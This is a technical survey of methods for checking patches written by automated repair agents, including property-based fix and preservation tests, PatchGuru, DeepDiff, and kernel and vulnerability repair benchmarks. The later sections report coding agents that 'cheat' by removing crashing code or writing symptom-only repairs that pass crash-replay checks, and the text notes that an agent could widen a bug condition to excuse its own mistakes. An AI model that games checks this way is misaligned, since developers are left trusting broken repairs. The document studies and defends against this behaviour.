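Kang and colleagues compared AutoCodeSherpa's tests with SpecRover's own verdicts and with tests by OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. OpenHands also used GPT-5-mini and had the best public results at reproducing issues from this benchmark. They compared the three tools on the 396 patches for which all three had produced a test. A patch counted as correct only if it passed the developers' tests and, on manual inspection, behaved the same way as the developers' patch. Of the 396 patches, 151 were correct and 245 were wrong.

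| | AutoCodeSherpa | SpecRover | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches rejected, of 245 | 105 (43%) | 29 (12%) | 47 (19%) |
| Correct patches rejected, of 151 | 19 (13%) | 4 (3%) | 15 (10%) |
| Share of accepted patches that were correct | 49% | 40% | 41% |
| Share of rejected patches that were wrong | 85% | 88% | 76% |

Of all the patches, 38% were correct. Among those that passed AutoCodeSherpa's test, the share was still only 49%. Failing the test was more informative, since 85% of the patches that failed were wrong, compared with 62% of all patches.

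These percentages depend on how good the repair agent is. Suppose that 70% of an agent's patches are correct and that the test still accepts 57% of wrong patches and rejects 13% of correct ones. About 78% of the patches that pass would then be correct, but only 59% of those that fail would be wrong. If more than about 77% of the agent's patches were correct, most of the rejected ones would be correct. A developer with a strong repair agent therefore has more reason to look at the failing input before discarding a patch.

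The comparison with SpecRover probably exaggerates AutoCodeSherpa's advantage. SpecRover had already used its reviewer to revise the patches, so many of the wrong patches that the reviewer could recognise were no longer in the set. In Ruan and colleagues' evaluation, on other issues from the same family of benchmarks, the reviewer rejected 51 of 77 wrong patches and 16 of 42 correct ones. OpenHands is a fairer baseline because it was not used to produce the patches. AutoCodeSherpa rejected more than twice as many wrong patches as OpenHands, and only four more correct ones.

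Other researchers have filtered patches with ordinary example-based tests, which rejected more of the correct patches. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) describes e-Otter++, which writes several tests for each issue. Applied to patches from leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, its tests kept between 47.9% and 72.8% of the correct patches and substantially raised the share of correct patches among those kept. AutoCodeSherpa's tests kept 87.4% of the correct patches, but the two experiments used different patches, so they don't show which method is better overall.

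### Why 140 wrong patches passed

Kang and colleagues examined the 140 wrong patches that AutoCodeSherpa's tests had accepted and found three reasons.

The first is that 53 tests checked only for an exception, so a symptom-only repair could pass. AutoCodeSherpa's design may encourage such tests because it represents O as an expected type of exception, and when an issue reports a crash, the simplest choice is the crash itself. The 53 wrong patches that passed these tests may not all be symptom-only repairs, since a patch can remove the cause of a crash and still compute the wrong result. To catch either kind, the tests would also have needed to check the result. If they had done so and caught all 53 patches, AutoCodeSherpa would have rejected 64% of the wrong patches instead of 43%.

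For another 51 patches, the issue described the wrong behaviour but not exactly what the program should do instead, so the test could check only that the reported behaviour was gone. Kang and colleagues estimate that the project's existing regression tests might have caught 11 of these patches. Catching the other 40 would have required information from outside the issue, such as the documentation or an answer from a developer.

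The remaining 36 patches fixed the reported problem but lacked further changes that the developers had made in their own patches. A test based on the issue can't be expected to check for these changes. Counting these patches as correct would raise the share of correct patches among those that passed from 49% to 62%. The strict definition of a correct patch therefore explains part of the tests' apparent weakness.

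In 15 of the 19 false rejections, the model wrote an incorrect test even though the issue contained enough information. Kang and colleagues found no common pattern in these mistakes. In three other cases, the issue described a change to the code, with little or nothing about the faulty behaviour. In the last, the reporter had shown the behaviour in images, which AutoCodeSherpa can't read.

### A condition in the wrong function

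The Django issue django-14539 shows how a diagnosis can pass these checks without identifying the root cause. It reports a bug in `urlize`, which turns web addresses in text into links. Django has two functions with this name. The one in `html.py` creates the links, and the one in `defaultfilters.py` simply calls it. The issue doesn't specify which one, and AutoCodeSherpa's input and infection conditions both concerned the function in `defaultfilters.py`.

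The outer function passes its input to the inner one, so the same inputs trigger the bug in both. As in the packet example, comparing runs therefore can't show which function contains the cause. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations sometimes describe something correlated with the bug instead of its cause.

A correct repair in `html.py` could still pass a test based on this diagnosis, because the repair also changes what the outer function returns. But an agent could instead correct only the outer function. That patch would also pass the test, but it would leave the bug in place for any code that calls the inner function directly. A programmer who used the diagnosis as an explanation of the bug would look in the wrong file.

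### Giving the diagnosis to a repair agent

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis helps an agent write a patch. They had a model convert the conditions into a report in plain English and added it to the issue text for Agentless, a simple repair tool that follows a fixed sequence of steps and doesn't explore the code freely. They chose Agentless because its results depend heavily on the information it receives. Agentless produced ten patches for each issue for which AutoCodeSherpa had generated all three kinds of condition.

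The share of plausible patches rose from 29.2% to 47.0%, and the share of issues with at least one plausible patch rose from 43.6% to 57.8%. Plausible patches passed the developers' reproduction test, but Kang and colleagues didn't check how many of them were correct. Agentless also ranked the right file first in 78.2% of cases, up from 65.7%.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of stating the diagnosis as conditions. AutoCodeSherpa's agents had searched the code and run many tests before Agentless started, and a plain summary of their findings might have helped as much. The report's wording mattered too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the shortest and vaguest reports and made more mistakes in its infection conditions, and the number of plausible patches rose by only 11% with it, compared with 61% with GPT-5-mini.

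In a sample of 30 issues that Agentless failed to resolve even with the report, nearly half of the reports explained how the bug occurred but not what the program should do instead. Many wrong patches had passed the tests because of the same omission. Only 6.7% of the reports were misleading.

### Newer models reject more patches of both kinds

These experiments used older models: GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a frontier model from 2026, but *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary test suites that models write from issues. It ran them on 82,579 patches for 619 issues in ten programming languages. On average, each issue had 45 patches that passed the official tests and 89 that failed them.

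| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

AutoCodeSherpa's tests rejected 43% of wrong patches and accepted 87% of correct ones. All three models' tests rejected a far larger share of wrong patches but accepted a smaller share of correct ones, partly because a suite accepts a patch only if every test passes. If 38% of the patches were correct, as in the SpecRover set, a patch that passed Opus 5's tests would have about a 75% chance of being correct, compared with 49% for AutoCodeSherpa's.

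The models alone don't explain the difference. Lu and colleagues' wrong patches all fail the official tests, whereas Kang and colleagues also counted patches as wrong if they passed those tests but behaved differently from the developers' patch, and such patches are harder to catch. However, Lu and colleagues removed issues that current models could easily reproduce, which makes their task harder than average.

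The results also confirm that failing before the developers' repair and passing after it is a weak standard for a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites met this standard for 59.3% of the issues. They both met it and judged every collected patch correctly for only 9.2% of the issues, and no other model did better.

One of the failures involved Caddy, a web server that couldn't start when its `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one. However, it didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. The official tests check that order, but the issue doesn't mention it. GPT-5.6 Sol's test also rejected a correct patch because it required an error message when the setting was empty. Neither the issue nor the official tests require that message. Generating more lists of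 addresses wouldn't have corrected either mistake, because both were about what the program is supposed to do.

### A written specification that nobody runs

A diagnosis can also guide the review of a patch without becoming a test. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters for Google's internal repair agent. The first is a model that reads the bug report and predicts whether the agent is likely to succeed. If not, the agent doesn't attempt a repair. The second judges the finished patches.

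To judge a patch, a model first writes a "fix specification" from the bug report and the original versions of the files that the patch changes. The specification is free text, typically a diagnosis and a list of what a correct change must achieve. In a second call, the model receives the specification, the patch and the results of any tests the agent ran, and decides whether the patch fixes the bug. Because the specification isn't run as code, it can include requirements that would be hard to express as a test, but the model has to predict the program's behavior from the text of the patch.

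Cambronero and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 174 bugs that people had reported at Google. The agent attempted each bug 20 times. Among the patches that passed the build and regression checks, 19% were correct, meaning that they passed a hidden test. Among those that the model accepted, 30% were. The model rejected 58% of the wrong patches that reached it and 24% of the correct ones. Without a specification, it read the log of the agent's work instead, accepted nearly everything and rejected only 7% of the wrong patches. (The study also gives lower false acceptance rates, 28% with a specification and 64% without, which seem to include patches that earlier checks had removed.)

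The share of patches that were correct before filtering differs too much for a direct comparison with AutoCodeSherpa, but changes in odds allow a rough one. Acceptance by Google's model multiplied the odds that a patch was correct by about 1.8, compared with about 1.5 for passing AutoCodeSherpa's test. Rejection by Google's model multiplied the odds that a patch was wrong by about 2.4, compared with about 3.4 for failing AutoCodeSherpa's test. Execution may therefore make rejections more reliable, but not acceptances. This evidence is only suggestive because the bugs, models and definitions of a correct patch were all different.

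Google's model also gives a confidence score, which developers can use to see fewer but better patches. Showing only the top tenth raised the chance that a single patch was correct from 14% to 29%. Adding the first filter raised that chance to 53%, but left patches for only 12 of the 174 bugs.

The written specification added less when a reproduction test already existed. On 50 bugs that automatic checkers had found, such as memory errors and data races, half of the patches that passed the reproduction test were acceptable. The strictest filter raised this to 62% with a specification and 65% without one. Patches that pass a reproduction test are presumably hard to judge by reading. Cambronero and colleagues name property-based tests like AutoCodeSherpa's as a promising addition, but neither study tried the combination.

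Some incorrect patches were accepted because the specification itself was wrong. In one case, a function had to produce a different link for results from a tool called the Test Sequencer. The developers recognised these results by a field named `ts_version`. The repair agent guessed from existing test files that the field was `archive_file`, and the specification contained the same error. The patch therefore met the specification, and the model accepted it. A property-based test written from this specification would also have accepted the patch, because it would have generated records with an `archive_file` field, failed on the old code and passed on the patched code.

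The model wrongly accepted another patch in a case where the specification was too broad. A bug report asked for whole amounts of money to appear without decimals when a customer paid partly with reward points, but the specification applied this rule to every amount in the field. The agent's patch changed a setting that affected all payments. Running the old and new code on a payment without points would have shown that its decimals had disappeared.

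## Checking what the repair must leave unchanged

A fix property covers only the inputs that trigger the bug, so a repair can pass it and still damage the rest of the program. Suppose an agent corrects the faulty line in the binary search tree's `delete` function but also breaks the branch for a node without a right child:

```python
    elif node.right is None:
        return None                  # was: return node.left
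```

Deleting such a node now discards its left subtree. The fix property can't detect this, however many trees it generates, because it deletes only nodes with two children. The successor that `delete` then removes never has a left child, so the damaged branch never runs. Even the strict version, which compares all the remaining keys, passes with this patch.

The preservation property covers the other deletions, and the old program supplies the expected results:

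```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1, unique=True), st.data())
def test_preservation(keys, data):
    target = data.draw(st.sampled_from(keys))
    assume(not in_C(build(keys), target))       # outside the bug condition
    before = old_delete(build(keys), target)
    after = new_delete(build(keys), target)
    assert in_order(before) == in_order(after)
```

Each version gets its own copy of the tree because `delete` changes the tree it receives. The bad patch fails on a tree with only two keys, where the old program deletes one key and keeps the other, but the patched program returns an empty tree. Kiro records the old results in advance, whereas a test that runs both versions can try new inputs on each run.

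Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, distinguish patches that fix only some of the failing inputs from patches that break working ones. They used EvoSuite to generate tests from faulty Java programs and gave these tests to the repair tool Nopol. The extra tests reduced the damage to working behaviour for 16 of the 19 bugs where it had occurred. They did little for incomplete repairs, because the faulty program can supply only the wrong answer for an input that triggers the bug.

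### When the old behaviour is also wrong

The preservation test assumes that the old program is right wherever the bug condition C is false. If C is too narrow, the test defends the bug on the inputs that C leaves out. An example from Yu and colleagues, rewritten here in Python, makes this easy to see:

```python
def add(x, y):
    if x == 10:
        return x - y
    return x + y
```

A user reports that `add(10, 8)` returns 2. Suppose the diagnosis wrongly limits the bug to positive values of `y`, so C is `x == 10 and y > 0`. For `add(10, -3)`, the old program returns 13 instead of 7, so the preservation test takes 13 as the expected value and rejects the correct repair. A patch that changes only the faulty condition, to `x == 10 and y < 0`, passes both the fix property and the preservation test.

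The same thing can happen with real vulnerabilities. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DEEPDIFF*, describe a bug in OpenSC, a library for smart cards. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```c
if (rv == 0) {
    release(file);
    if (rv < 0) return rv;        // report the error
}
len = min(file->size, BUFFER_SIZE);
```

A negative `rv` signals an error, and the inner line leaves the function only in that case. When `rv` is 0, the program frees `file`, carries on and then reads the freed memory. The developers changed the outer condition to `rv < 0`.

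The crash happens only when `rv` = 0, so a diagnosis based on the crash would make `rv` = 0 the bug condition. But the same mistaken check also skips the `if` block when `rv` is negative, so the program ignores real errors. A preservation test for negative values would require the program to keep ignoring those errors. It would therefore reject the developers' repair, yet accept a patch that deletes the whole `if` block, which stops the crash but still ignores errors.

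Sarker and Lahiri treat the new behaviour for negative values as a separate change that the developers intended. It can equally be seen as part of the fix for the same bug, with `rv` ≤ 0 as the bug's condition. Finding that condition means asking when the faulty line does the wrong thing, which may be more often than it crashes.

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) gives some evidence of how often old behaviour is wrong. Its tool, Testora, found 30 pull requests that had changed a program's behaviour in a way their developers had not intended. Nineteen introduced a bug, but the other 11 accidentally fixed one. For example, a change meant to speed up the data library pandas also stopped an exception when users grouped a table by a column with missing values. A strict preservation test would have required the exception to remain. These pull requests had many purposes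 besides fixing bugs, so the proportion may differ for repairs.

### Protecting only behaviour known to be right

A preservation test doesn't have to cover every input outside C. Ismayilzada, Ur Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Poracle*, let the developer choose a *preservation condition* φ, which covers the inputs for which the old and new programs must agree:

φ(v) ⟹ old(v) = new(v)

A cautious developer can leave doubtful inputs out of both φ and C. This avoids false rejections on those inputs, but a bad patch can mishandle them without being caught. Poracle generates inputs, runs the old program on each, and runs the patched program only if φ holds. It rejects the patch as soon as the two programs behave differently.

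For 77 real Java bugs, Ismayilzada and colleagues wrote conditions of four kinds:

| Preservation condition | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The old program throws no exception | 29 |
| The input is not the special case that triggers the bug | 20 |
| The old result meets a general requirement, such as not being negative | 16 |
| The old result agrees with a second implementation | 12 |

The last kind best avoids preserving a bug, because the old result counts as correct only when another source confirms it. The most common kind is weaker because a program can return a wrong answer without throwing an exception, just as OpenSC ignored errors without crashing.

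Poracle was tested on 458 patches, and 99% of those it rejected were wrong. The researchers wrote the conditions themselves, and a developer working on an unfamiliar bug may write them less accurately. For one bug in a Java mathematics library, Poracle rejected every wrong patch in the set and kept the correct one. An earlier tool by Xiong and colleagues, which measures how similarly the old and new programs execute, rejected none of the wrong patches for that bug.

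### Adding the changes that should happen

A patch that changes nothing passes every preservation test. Testora also misses patches that fail to make the intended change, because it only examines differences between the old and new versions, and here both give the same wrong result. A language model writes up to 40 short programs that use the changed code, and Testora runs them on both versions and compares what they print and which exceptions they raise. If the results differ, the model uses the pull request's text to classify the difference as intended or unintended.

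*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also checks the intended change. The tool collects a pull request's title, description, discussion and linked issues, and extracts the changed function with the code it depends on. A language model uses these to write a *comparison program* that contains both versions of the function, test inputs, and three kinds of assertion, which cover what must stay the same, how existing behaviour should change, and what any new functionality should do.

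One pull request concerned marshmallow, a Python library for converting and checking data. Its URL validator rejected file addresses without a host name, such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`, and the patch was supposed to make it accept them. A simplified version of PatchGuru's comparison program looks like this:

```python
def outcome(version, url):
    try:
        return version(validator, url)
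    except ValidationError:
        return "rejected"

for url in ["https://example.org", "not a url"]:            # preserved
    assert outcome(old, url) == outcome(new, url)

for url in ["file:///etc/passwd", "FILE:///etc/passwd"]:    # changed
    assert outcome(old, url) == "rejected"
    assert outcome(new, url) == url
```

The first draft contained only the lowercase file address, and every assertion passed. PatchGuru then prompts the model to generalise the assertions and try edge cases. The model added the address in capitals, which the new version rejected. When an assertion fails, a model reviews the failure against the code and the pull request's text, then either reports a bug or corrects the assertion. Here it reported a bug, because the patch was meant to support file addresses and capitals make no difference in that part of a URL.

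Testora misses this bug because both versions reject the address in capitals. If C covered only addresses that begin with lowercase `file:///`, a preservation test would even require the new version to keep rejecting `FILE:///etc/passwd`.

Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru with GPT-5-mini on 400 merged pull requests from four Python projects. PatchGuru produced a working comparison program for 336 of them and issued 39 warnings. The researchers confirmed 24 of these as real mismatches between the code and its stated purpose, a precision of 0.62. Testora, using the same model on the same pull requests, issued 22 warnings, of which 7 were correct, a precision of 0.32. Only two of the confirmed problems appeared in both tools' warnings, and the number of bugs that both tools missed is unknown.

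In 7 of PatchGuru's 24 cases, the code behaved correctly but the description was wrong. The other 17 were bugs in the code. Twelve of these were previously unknown, and the developers have confirmed all of them and fixed eleven. One bug was a typical regression from a repair to Keras, a machine-learning library. The change fixed the handling of incomplete batches, but the new code silently accepted inputs of mismatched lengths that the old code had rejected. An assertion that both versions must raise an error for such inputs exposed the regression.

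Le-Cong and colleagues planted small faults in the patched functions to measure how strict PatchGuru's assertions were. The assertions caught 70% of the faults (their *mutation score*), compared with 58% for the projects' existing tests and 81% for both together.

Most failed assertions were false alarms. Without the review step, PatchGuru would have issued 195 warnings, and an estimated 25 of them would have been correct. An agent that rejected every patch that failed an assertion would therefore discard many good ones. Even after the review, 15 false warnings remained. Eight of them came from unrealistic inputs, because PatchGuru runs a function outside its normal surroundings and sometimes makes up the objects the function needs.

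PatchGuru derives the expected behavior from what a patch is meant to do, not from a diagnosis of the bug. This matters when an agent writes both the patch and its description. If the description is "return the tree unchanged when deletion fails", an assertion based on it will pass for a repair that does this and fixes only the symptom. A linked issue written by someone else gives some protection. In the marshmallow case, the explanation of which addresses the validator wrongly rejected came from the issue.

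PatchGuru also assumes that the old version is correct. If an assertion about the old function fails, PatchGuru treats this as the model's mistake and has the assertion rewritten. That is reasonable for finding bugs that a patch introduces, but it can turn an old bug into expected behaviour.

### Comparing a security patch with the vulnerable program

DeepDiff, Sarker and Lahiri's tool, needs no description of the patch. It compares the patched program with the vulnerable one on *benign* inputs, meaning inputs on which the vulnerable program doesn't crash. The patch must already stop the reported crash. If V is the vulnerable program, V′ the patched one and B the set of benign inputs that DeepDiff has run, then

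V′ is plausible ⟺ V and V′ behave the same on every input in B.

This meaning of "plausible" is narrower than "passes the available tests". An input on which the two programs differ is called a *witness*, and a developer can rerun and inspect it.

In another OpenSC vulnerability, a function converted a name to a number and stored a file at that position in an array without checking that the array was long enough. One wrong patch reversed the test for a successful conversion, so the function rejected every name it could convert, including the one in the crash report. This patch compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Comparing the two programs on any ordinary name reveals the error, because the vulnerable program creates the file and the patched one doesn't.

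To find such inputs, DeepDiff has Claude Opus 4.6 read both versions of the code. Without running anything, the model describes inputs that should make the versions behave differently, the path each version would take, and the visible effect. An agent turns each description into a concrete input. DeepDiff discards inputs that crash the vulnerable program, runs both versions on the rest, and compares the values that the affected function writes to its variables.

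Sarker and Lahiri tested several variants on 385 patches that stopped the reported crash. Of these, 134 were the developers' own patches or equivalent to them. The other 251 were wrong patches that the researchers made by introducing small errors into the developers' patches.

| How DeepDiff looks for differences | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs variations of the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
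| Runs inputs that a model wrote from the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Runs inputs based on the model's predicted differences for that patch | 64% | 18% |
| Same, but also runs the inputs written for other patches | 71% | 30% |
| Relies on the model's predictions without running anything | 79% | 19% |

Comparing the two versions is essential. When the researchers ran the inputs from the third row but looked only for new crashes and build failures, they caught just 6% of the wrong patches.

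Reading the code caught more wrong patches than running it. This may be partly due to how the researchers made the wrong patches, since a reversed condition or an off-by-one error is often easy to spot in a short patch. Agents' mistakes may be less obvious. The predictions were also often hard to reproduce. DeepDiff ran 2,898 benign inputs written from the predictions, and only 65% produced a difference.

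DeepDiff can't replace a fix property, because for inputs that used to crash the program, it checks only that the crash is gone. In the packet example, clamping the copy to 64 bytes doesn't change how the program handles packets that used to work. DeepDiff would therefore accept the clamp, although the program now processes packets that it should reject.

### Choosing what to compare

The old and new versions can differ in their return values, exceptions, printed output, files, database entries and internal state. A useful comparison covers everything that other code or users rely on. That includes the picture for JFreeChart's `draw` method and the map of consumers for RocketMQ.

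A test that compares too much can reject correct repairs. The tree test above compares the keys but not the tree's shape. A correct repair might replace a deleted node with the next smaller key instead of the next larger one, which gives a different shape with the same keys in the same order. A test that compared shapes would reject this repair, and should do so only if other code depends on the shape. DeepDiff compares internal variables, so it can flag a patch that only renames one. Sarker and Lahiri attribute 29% of their false alarms to such weaknesses in the comparison.

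The expected result can differ from the old one. In a change to pandas, the old output had to equal the new output without its first and last elements. PatchGuru turned this into the assertion `pre_out == post_out[1:-1]`, which revealed that the patch worked for one type of text data but not for another.

Some programs give different results between runs even without a patch. Running the old version twice on the same input shows how much variation to expect. Fixing the random seed, the clock and the time zone removes some of it, and a small tolerance allows for rounding. A test can also ignore memory addresses and the order of items in an unordered set, but if it ignores the order of a sorted list, it would accept a patch that breaks the sorting.

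Testora reruns any test that shows a difference and discards it if the difference disappears. This removes much of the noise but can hide a new fault that depends on timing. If the old program fails in none of 100 runs and the patched program fails in 10, a single rerun will miss the fault about nine times out of ten. Comparing failure rates over many runs is slower but would reveal it.

### When a preservation test fails on the repair

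A preservation test passes on the old program by design, so a failure on the repaired one shows only that the program's behavior has changed. DeepDiff flags 64% of wrong patches and 18% of correct ones, so if 30 of 100 patches are wrong, it would flag about 19 wrong patches and 13 correct ones. Someone still has to look at the failing input and decide which version is right, using a source independent of both, such as the documentation or a second implementation.

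If only the old result was right, the repair has broken something. If both are acceptable, the comparison was too strict. If the old result was wrong for the same reason as the reported bug, C was too narrow, and the input belongs in the fix property with the correct expected value. If it was wrong for another reason, the repair has accidentally fixed a different bug. The developer can keep that fix, but should record it as a separate change and give it its own test.

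Widening C also lets an agent excuse its own mistakes, because it removes the failing input from the preservation test. A simple safeguard is to require that the old program violate the postcondition P on every input added to C. In the OpenSC example, P would require the function to return an error when `rv` is negative. The old program doesn't return one, so widening C is justified. For the broken tree patch, P requires the other keys to remain in the tree after a deletion. The old program already keeps them when it deletes a node without a right child, so the agent can't move that case into C and has to correct its patch.

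## Do the checks catch repairs that only remove the symptom?

An easy way to stop a crash is to skip the code that crashes, and a preservation test accepts this if the patch changes nothing else. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, found coding agents doing this in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Their benchmark contains 534 kernel bugs found by Syzkaller, a *fuzzer*, which runs software on huge numbers of mutated inputs and records those that crash it. A crawler looks for new bugs every week, so agents can face bugs that developers fixed after the model's training data ended.

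Each agent received a crash report and a program that reproduces the crash. Many patches stopped the crash without matching the developers' repair, and Huang and colleagues describe three common kinds of bad patch among them:

- **Early return.** The patch steers around the failing operation, or leaves the function before reaching it. jKali's patch for JFreeChart, which stopped all drawing, was of this kind.
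- **Silently substituted value.** The program should report an error, but the patch replaces the bad value with a valid one and carries on, as the clamp did with the packet length.
- **A hotfix that ignores related state.** The patch prevents the crash but leaves other data inconsistent or skips the matching error handling. A function might, for example, give up halfway without releasing memory it had reserved.

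Huang and colleagues give no count for each kind. Overall, the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, stopped 74% of the crashes, but only 20% of its patches also matched the developers' repair. A language model judged the match, which required the two patches to have the same structure and logic apart from variable names. A correct repair can look different, so the true share of valid patches lies between 20% and 74%.

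Another of their experiments suggests that testing only for the crash encourages symptom-only repairs. Gemini 3 Pro worked on the bugs with and without a command that builds the patched kernel and reruns the crashing program. It stopped 75.0% of the crashes with the command and 58.1% without it, but the share of bugs with a matching patch was nearly the same, at 15.3% and 15.0%. The share of crash-stopping patches that matched was therefore lower with the command, at 20% compared with 26%. Some of the additional patches may be correct repairs of a different design, but Huang and colleagues attribute part of the increase in stopped crashes to patches that only suppress the crash.

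When the agent was also told which files the developers had changed, it stopped fewer crashes (69.4%) but matched the developers' repairs more often (17.2%). The differences are small, but they fit the idea that telling an agent where the cause is leads to better repairs.

Replaying the crash can miss a faulty patch, because many kernel crashes depend on timing. Huang and colleagues ran the crashing program 25 times on each patched kernel. If they had stopped after five runs, 285 of 5,340 patches would have wrongly appeared to stop the crash. The check can also wrongly reject a patch, since some patches fixed the reported bug but the program then triggered a separate, older one.

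### Four repairs of the tree bug

The binary search tree is small enough to show exactly which check catches which repair. Its `delete` function crashes under the bug condition C (two children, and a right child without a left subtree), as in the reported case of deleting 5 from a tree with the keys 3, 5 and 7. Here are four possible repairs, each of which goes into the branch for nodes with two children:

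```python
# Correct: search the whole right subtree
successor = _find_min(node.right)

# Special case: recognise the reported tree
if in_order(node) == [3, 5, 7]:
    return build([3, 7])

# Caught exception: return the tree unchanged
try:
    successor = _find_min(node.right.left)
except AttributeError:
    return node

# Lost subtree: return only the left side when C holds
if node.right.left is None:
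    return node.left
```

The table shows how they perform on four checks. The first replays the reported deletion, and the others run on generated trees that satisfy C. P is Kiro's postcondition (nothing crashes, the deleted key is gone, and any keys left are in order). The last check also requires that all the other keys remain.

| Repair | Reported deletion doesn't crash | No deletion in C crashes | Kiro's P | P, and all other keys remain |
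|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Special case | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Caught exception | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Lost subtree | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The special-case repair fails as soon as the generator produces another tree in C, such as one with the keys 3, 5 and 8. The repair that catches the exception never crashes, so it passes the second check on any number of trees, but it leaves the key that `delete` should have removed in the tree. The repair that loses a subtree does remove the key. But deleting 5 from the reported tree leaves only 3, and a single key is always in order, so P holds even though 7 has disappeared.

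Even a strict requirement needs varied inputs. If a test applied the last check only to the reported deletion, it would reject the caught exception and the lost subtree, but it would accept the special case, which returns exactly the right keys for that tree.

A preservation test accepts all four repairs, since none of them changes a deletion outside C.

### What more inputs reveal

Research on crash repair mostly relies on the second kind of check, with a fuzzer supplying the inputs. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, used it on 178 vulnerabilities from 30 open-source C and C++ projects. They compared their own agent, Kumushi, with PatchAgent, an earlier research tool, and Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. All three used GPT-5.2. (A fourth tool, LoopRepair, depends on symbolic execution, which failed on almost every program.)

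Kumushi also uses crash variants to look for the cause. It mutates the reported input, keeps the mutated inputs that still crash the program, and records which functions run before each crash. It then gives the model a ranked list of 20 functions that are likely to matter. The list is meant to direct the model to functions upstream of the crash, which a single crash report may not include.

Wang and colleagues first checked the patches by replaying the reported crash and running the project's tests. They then tested the patches against crash variants from 12 hours of fuzzing.

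| Tool | Patches that passed replay and tests | Of these, crashed on a variant |
|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | 154 | 26 (17%) |
| Codex | 174 | 21 (12%) |
| Kumushi | 175 | 23 (13%) |

PatchAgent's 26 failures are 14.6% of all 178 bugs. Across the three tools, about one patch in seven stopped the reported crash but not a closely related one. A few of these failures may come from a different bug, because mutation sometimes triggers one.

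The fuzzer made its variants by mutating the reported input, without a diagnosis. Such variants tend to stay close to that input, whereas a diagnosis can identify a trigger that differs from it in many places. They also can't target mistakes in a particular patch if the fuzzer runs on the unpatched program.

In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a repair and another tries to attack the repaired program in a new way. Every attack that works becomes a test that the next version has to pass. The attacks have to exploit the same weakness as the one in the original report, and P2Patch runs each attack to confirm that it works.

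Their main example shows how a correct account of a bug can still lead to an incomplete repair. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a target folder, but an archive could contain an entry named `../escape.txt`, which the library wrote outside that folder. In 2016, the developers added a check in the right place. It required the file's full path to begin with the folder's path, but compared the two as plain text:

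```
/tmp/x/target            the target folder
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f     a file in a different folder
```

The second path begins with the same characters as the first, so the check accepted it. More than nine years later, the developers fixed the check by adding a path separator to the comparison, so a path must now begin with `/tmp/x/target/`.

The property-based test here only has to check that no file ends up outside the target folder, but its generator is harder to write. Random file names would almost never start with `../target_`, so a tester would have to build some entries from the target folder's own name. The diagnosis suggests this if it describes the boundary as "inside this folder" and not just as "names containing `..`".

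In 41% of runs on 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, the attacking agent found another working attack after the patch had stopped the first. Iranmanesh and colleagues scored the final patches on a separate set of attacks that neither agent had seen. P2Patch's patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official repair also blocks, compared with 78.1% for Claude Code, which worked from the same report in a single pass. Of the attacks that still worked after the official repair, P2Patch's patches blocked 62.5% and Claude Code's blocked 42.1%. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps in the official repairs.

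### What only a stricter requirement reveals

AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities that Meta released in 2025, fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes to look for crashes. It then checks for wrong results by comparing the program's internal state with that of a version containing the developers' repair.

Because the two patches may change different functions, AutoPatchBench finds a function further up the chain of calls that leads to both changes. A debugger records that function's arguments, local variables and return value in each version. If these differ on any of the inputs collected by fuzzing, the patch fails. To allow for random values, AutoPatchBench runs each input three times and ignores anything that varies between runs.

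Meta tested several models on a subset of 113 vulnerabilities whose cause was in a single function. A simple repair program gave the model the crash report and the functions named in it, then replayed the crash to check each patch. The models stopped the crash for about 60% of the vulnerabilities, but only 5% to 11% had a patch that also passed fuzzing and the comparison. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 61.1% to 5.3%.

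Security experts then examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived fuzzing, and accepted only five. The comparison had passed all five and failed 32 of the 39 that the experts rejected, but it had wrongly passed the other seven. In a number of cases, for example, the crashing input never reached the code where the debugger was meant to record the state, so there was nothing to compare.

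These models are old, and the set-up encouraged repairs that only removed the symptom, because the model had to change a function named in the crash report even when the cause was elsewhere. Meta also found that models "cheated" more often, for example by removing the code that crashed, when they retried in the same conversation after a failed attempt.

In Meta's example of a repair, a function copies text into a buffer with room for eight characters, and longer text overflows it. The patched version copies only the first seven characters. This repair is correct if the program is allowed to shorten the text. Otherwise, it removes the overflow but silently replaces the text with a shortened version.

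Wang and colleagues also had experts look at the patches that survived. Three raters examined each of the 305 patches by Codex and Kumushi that had passed the replay, the project's tests and all the variants. They classified 57 as symptom-only, 34 by Codex and 23 by Kumushi. Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how many bad patches extra inputs can expose:

| | AutoPatchBench, Llama 4 Maverick | Codex and Kumushi, GPT-5.2 |
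|---|---|---|
| Patches that stopped the reported crash | 73 | 349 |
| Crashed on other inputs | 29 | 44 |
| Survived, but experts objected | 39 | 57 |
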